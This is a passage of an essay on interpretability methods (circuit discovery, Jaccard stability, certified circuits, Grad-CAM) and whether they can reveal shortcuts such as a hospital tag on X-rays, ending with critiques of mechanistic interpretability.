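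A search that removes components permanently, as ACDC and Vi-CD do, will keep only one of the two detectors, and which one depends on the order of testing. If the search tests the tag detector first, the score stays at 4 without it, so the search removes it. Removing the bone detector would then lower the score to 0, so it stays. The resulting circuit contains only the bone detector and has a faithfulness of 1. If the search starts with the bone detector, the circuit contains only the tag detector and also has a faithfulness of 1. The same model and pair of X-rays can therefore produce either a circuit that would reassure a doctor or one that would alarm her.

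A completeness test would reveal the error, as it did with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, but a faithfulness score alone gives no reason to run one. Such redundancy is likely wherever the shortcut and the proper cue usually appear together in the training data.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class circuit 20 times, each with a different sample of 128 pictures. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The similarities ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits with 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89.

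A stable core of 34.5 per cent of the edges appeared in at least nine out of ten searches for the same class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. This is a problem for anyone tracing written text through CLIP, because Hufe and colleagues found that attention heads carry that information.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to real redundancy in the model, where several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. They suggest treating each search as one draw from a range of plausible circuits. They may be right, but similarity rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 pictures to 128, so some of the remaining variation may be sampling noise. Either way, a single search that finds no trace of a shortcut is weaker evidence of its absence than 20 searches that all find none.

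In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit and count how many reproduce the network's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR ("exactly one of the two"). They then ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

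Each circuit also had many interpretations. XOR can mean "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the neurons' values often fitted several readings. Méloux and colleagues counted an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but more than one remained.

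They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These are toy models, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large transformers may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

Two circuits can differ in a way that matters for shortcuts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a network of six components whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are active. Their inputs are abstract, but let the first stand for the hospital tag and the second for immature bones:

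| Component | Active when |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | The bones are immature |
| $v_2$, $v_3$ | The tag is present |
| $v_4$, $v_5$ | Exactly one of the two cues is present |
| $v_6$ | Never |

The pairs $v_2, v_3$ and $v_4, v_5$ cancel, so the bones always determine the answer. Erasing the tag never changes the answer, so the network's reliance on the tag is zero.

The component $v_1$ is a faithful circuit by itself, and so is the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$. The pair gives 1 when exactly one of its components is active, which is $v_2$ when both cues are present and $v_4$ when only the tag is missing. With mature bones, both components are active or both are inactive, so the pair gives 0. This second circuit is right for every input, and it stops working if either component is removed. An engineer who found it would see a tag detector and conclude that the model had learned the shortcut.

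A search for the smallest circuit would return $v_1$, but Hadad and colleagues prove that the usual method of removing one component at a time can stop at a much larger circuit. For example, it might return $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not. Simplicity isn't a reliable guide in larger networks either, and Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation. Here, editing the tag out of the X-ray answers the question without requiring a choice between circuits.

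### What a certified circuit guarantees

Two groups have answered the instability with mathematical guarantees, and it is easy to read more into these than they contain.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the choice of pictures. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each picture of the class at random with a fixed probability $p$, and search for a circuit in what remains.
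2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Keep a component only if its estimated chance of appearing is reliably above a threshold $\tau$. Leave out those that appear rarely and those on which the searches disagree.

The circuit is then certain, with 99.9 per cent confidence, to stay the same under any $r$ changes to the collection of pictures, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

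A change means adding, deleting or replacing one picture. The main image experiments used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which makes the fraction 1.17. This rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger collections allow guarantees that cover up to 59 changes.

This procedure doesn't test whether a component responds to a proper cue. If every "pre-puberty" X-ray carries the hospital tag, so does every random subset, and a tag detector could receive almost every vote. The certificate would then show that the shortcut is a stable part of the circuit, which is useful only if somebody recognises the component as a tag detector.

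Certification may instead leave out a shortcut that appears in only some of the pictures. In the circuit for "digital watch", the channels it left out responded mostly to things like hands and wrists. Without them, the circuit was 34 per cent smaller and its accuracy 26 per cent higher. Anani and colleagues count the removal of spurious cues among the method's strengths, but the channels are still in the model. If a bare wrist raises the model's score for "digital watch", a circuit without the wrist channels makes the model look less reliant on shortcuts than it is.

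The accuracy figures for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, point to the same problem. OOD-CV and ImageNet-A are collections of unusual or difficult photographs.

| Pictures | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that their circuits capture the concept itself. However, they test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so their test has the same gap as the accuracy test for Vi-CD. If a circuit is right on 94 per cent of pictures and the model on only 7 per cent, the circuit poorly describes how the model handles those pictures, and finding the cause of the model's mistakes requires a circuit that makes the same ones.

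Hadad and colleagues certify something else, the agreement between circuit and model around a given picture. If $f$ is the model and $f_C$ the circuit, they prove that

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The condition is that the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every picture $z$ in which no pixel value differs from the original $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. Ordinary circuits often fail it. On CIFAR-10, where $\epsilon$ was 0.015 and the changes were almost invisible, only 46.5 per cent of the circuits from a standard search met the condition. On handwritten digits, only 19.2 per cent did. The certified circuits all met it and were only slightly larger, but each took about 50 minutes to find on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the standard search. The networks were also tiny,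 with 72 channels in the one for CIFAR-10.

Erasing a white tag from a dark X-ray changes pixels by far more than 0.015, so the guarantee doesn't cover the comparison between the X-ray with and without the tag, which measures reliance on it. The tolerance $\delta$ was 2 points of class score for CIFAR-10, so a circuit could also omit a shortcut that added 1.5 points and still be certified.

A second guarantee requires the circuit to match the model's original output when the missing components are replaced with any values the model would compute for pictures near a chosen one. But if the original picture has a tint, so do its near neighbours. Suppose neither channel average in model R moves by more than 0.01 in such a neighbourhood. Replacing both channels then changes the score by at most 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.02 a circuit with no components would pass. Hadad and colleagues use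 larger neighbourhoods, which makes the test harder to pass, but a cue present throughout the neighbourhood can still contribute from outside the circuit.

### Naming the parts

Even with the right circuit, researchers can identify a shortcut only if they can tell what the circuit's components detect. They usually look at the pictures that activate a component most, as Anani and colleagues did for the watch. A channel whose top pictures all show wrists might respond to skin, straps or the angle from which people photograph watches.

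Training data with a strong shortcut makes this harder. If every X-ray of immature bones carries the tag, the top pictures for a tag detector and for a bone detector all show both features, and the two sets could be identical. The engineer could tell the detectors apart by erasing the tag from those pictures and measuring the component again, but would first have to notice the tag. Marks and colleagues avoided part of this problem by naming their text features from a large general collection, where gender and profession are less tightly linked than in the biographies.

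In an appendix, Hadad and colleagues use Grad-CAM heatmaps to compare a network that recognises traffic signs with two of its circuits, one certified and one found by an ordinary search. For a picture of a roundabout sign, the certified circuit's heatmap resembled the full model's, while the ordinary circuit's highlighted parts of the sign's interior less strongly. After an almost invisible change to the picture, only the ordinary circuit's heatmap shifted noticeably. They describe the comparison as informal and base no formal claim on it.

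The comparison has the weakness shown with models P and Q. In model R, the beak channel and the tint channel are active at the same position, so a circuit with only the beak channel, a circuit with only the tint channel and the full model all have the same Grad-CAM map after rescaling. A matching heatmap can't confirm that a circuit uses the same property as the model.

Hadad and colleagues also try to explain why one certified circuit for a picture of a bird contains an extra filter. Most of the disturbance they added to the picture lay below the bird, and this filter was the only one of the four in the circuit's first layer to respond strongly and positively there. They tentatively suggest that it helps to stabilise the circuit. But the filter's activation map, like a heatmap, shows only where the filter responds, so the reader has to guess what it responds to.

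We don't know whether people can use a circuit to find a shortcut they don't already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues gave heatmaps to people who had not been told about a planted cue, but no comparable blinded study of circuits seems to exist. In the SHIFT and CLIP experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut beforehand. A fair test would include normal models as well as models that rely on a shortcut, because a person who examines dozens of components will probably find something that looks suspicious in any network.

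### Is the whole approach misguided?

Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks through their internal parts, and some critics doubt that this can work at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour does not reduce to a few mechanisms a person could follow, so an explanation short enough to understand would leave out most of what matters. They recommend starting from overall behaviour and from patterns spread across many neurons.

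Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority that March. In its tests, an ordinary probe did better than sparse features at detecting harmful requests in kinds of text absent from the training data. This result is weaker evidence about unsuspected shortcuts, because nobody has labelled the examples that a probe would need. The team also reported that sparse features had helped somewhat in noticing spurious correlations in its datasets.

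Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete or unique to be useful, a position Méloux and colleagues set out but don't insist on. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, a circuit is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model.

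Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, changing the output without revealing how the model usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both claims can be true, because explaining how a model usually works is a different goal from predicting and manipulating it.

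By the pragmatic standard, identifying the text heads in CLIP was a success because switching them off made the model much harder to mislead, whether or not another set of heads would have done as well. It is also fair, by that standard, to compare this method with simpler tools, and blurring the text worked better. Prediction is a harder test of a diagnosis. The two faithful circuits in Hadad and colleagues' network give identical answers on every input, yet only one contains a tag detector. An engineer who expected erasing the tag to change the answer would discover her mistake only by making the edit.
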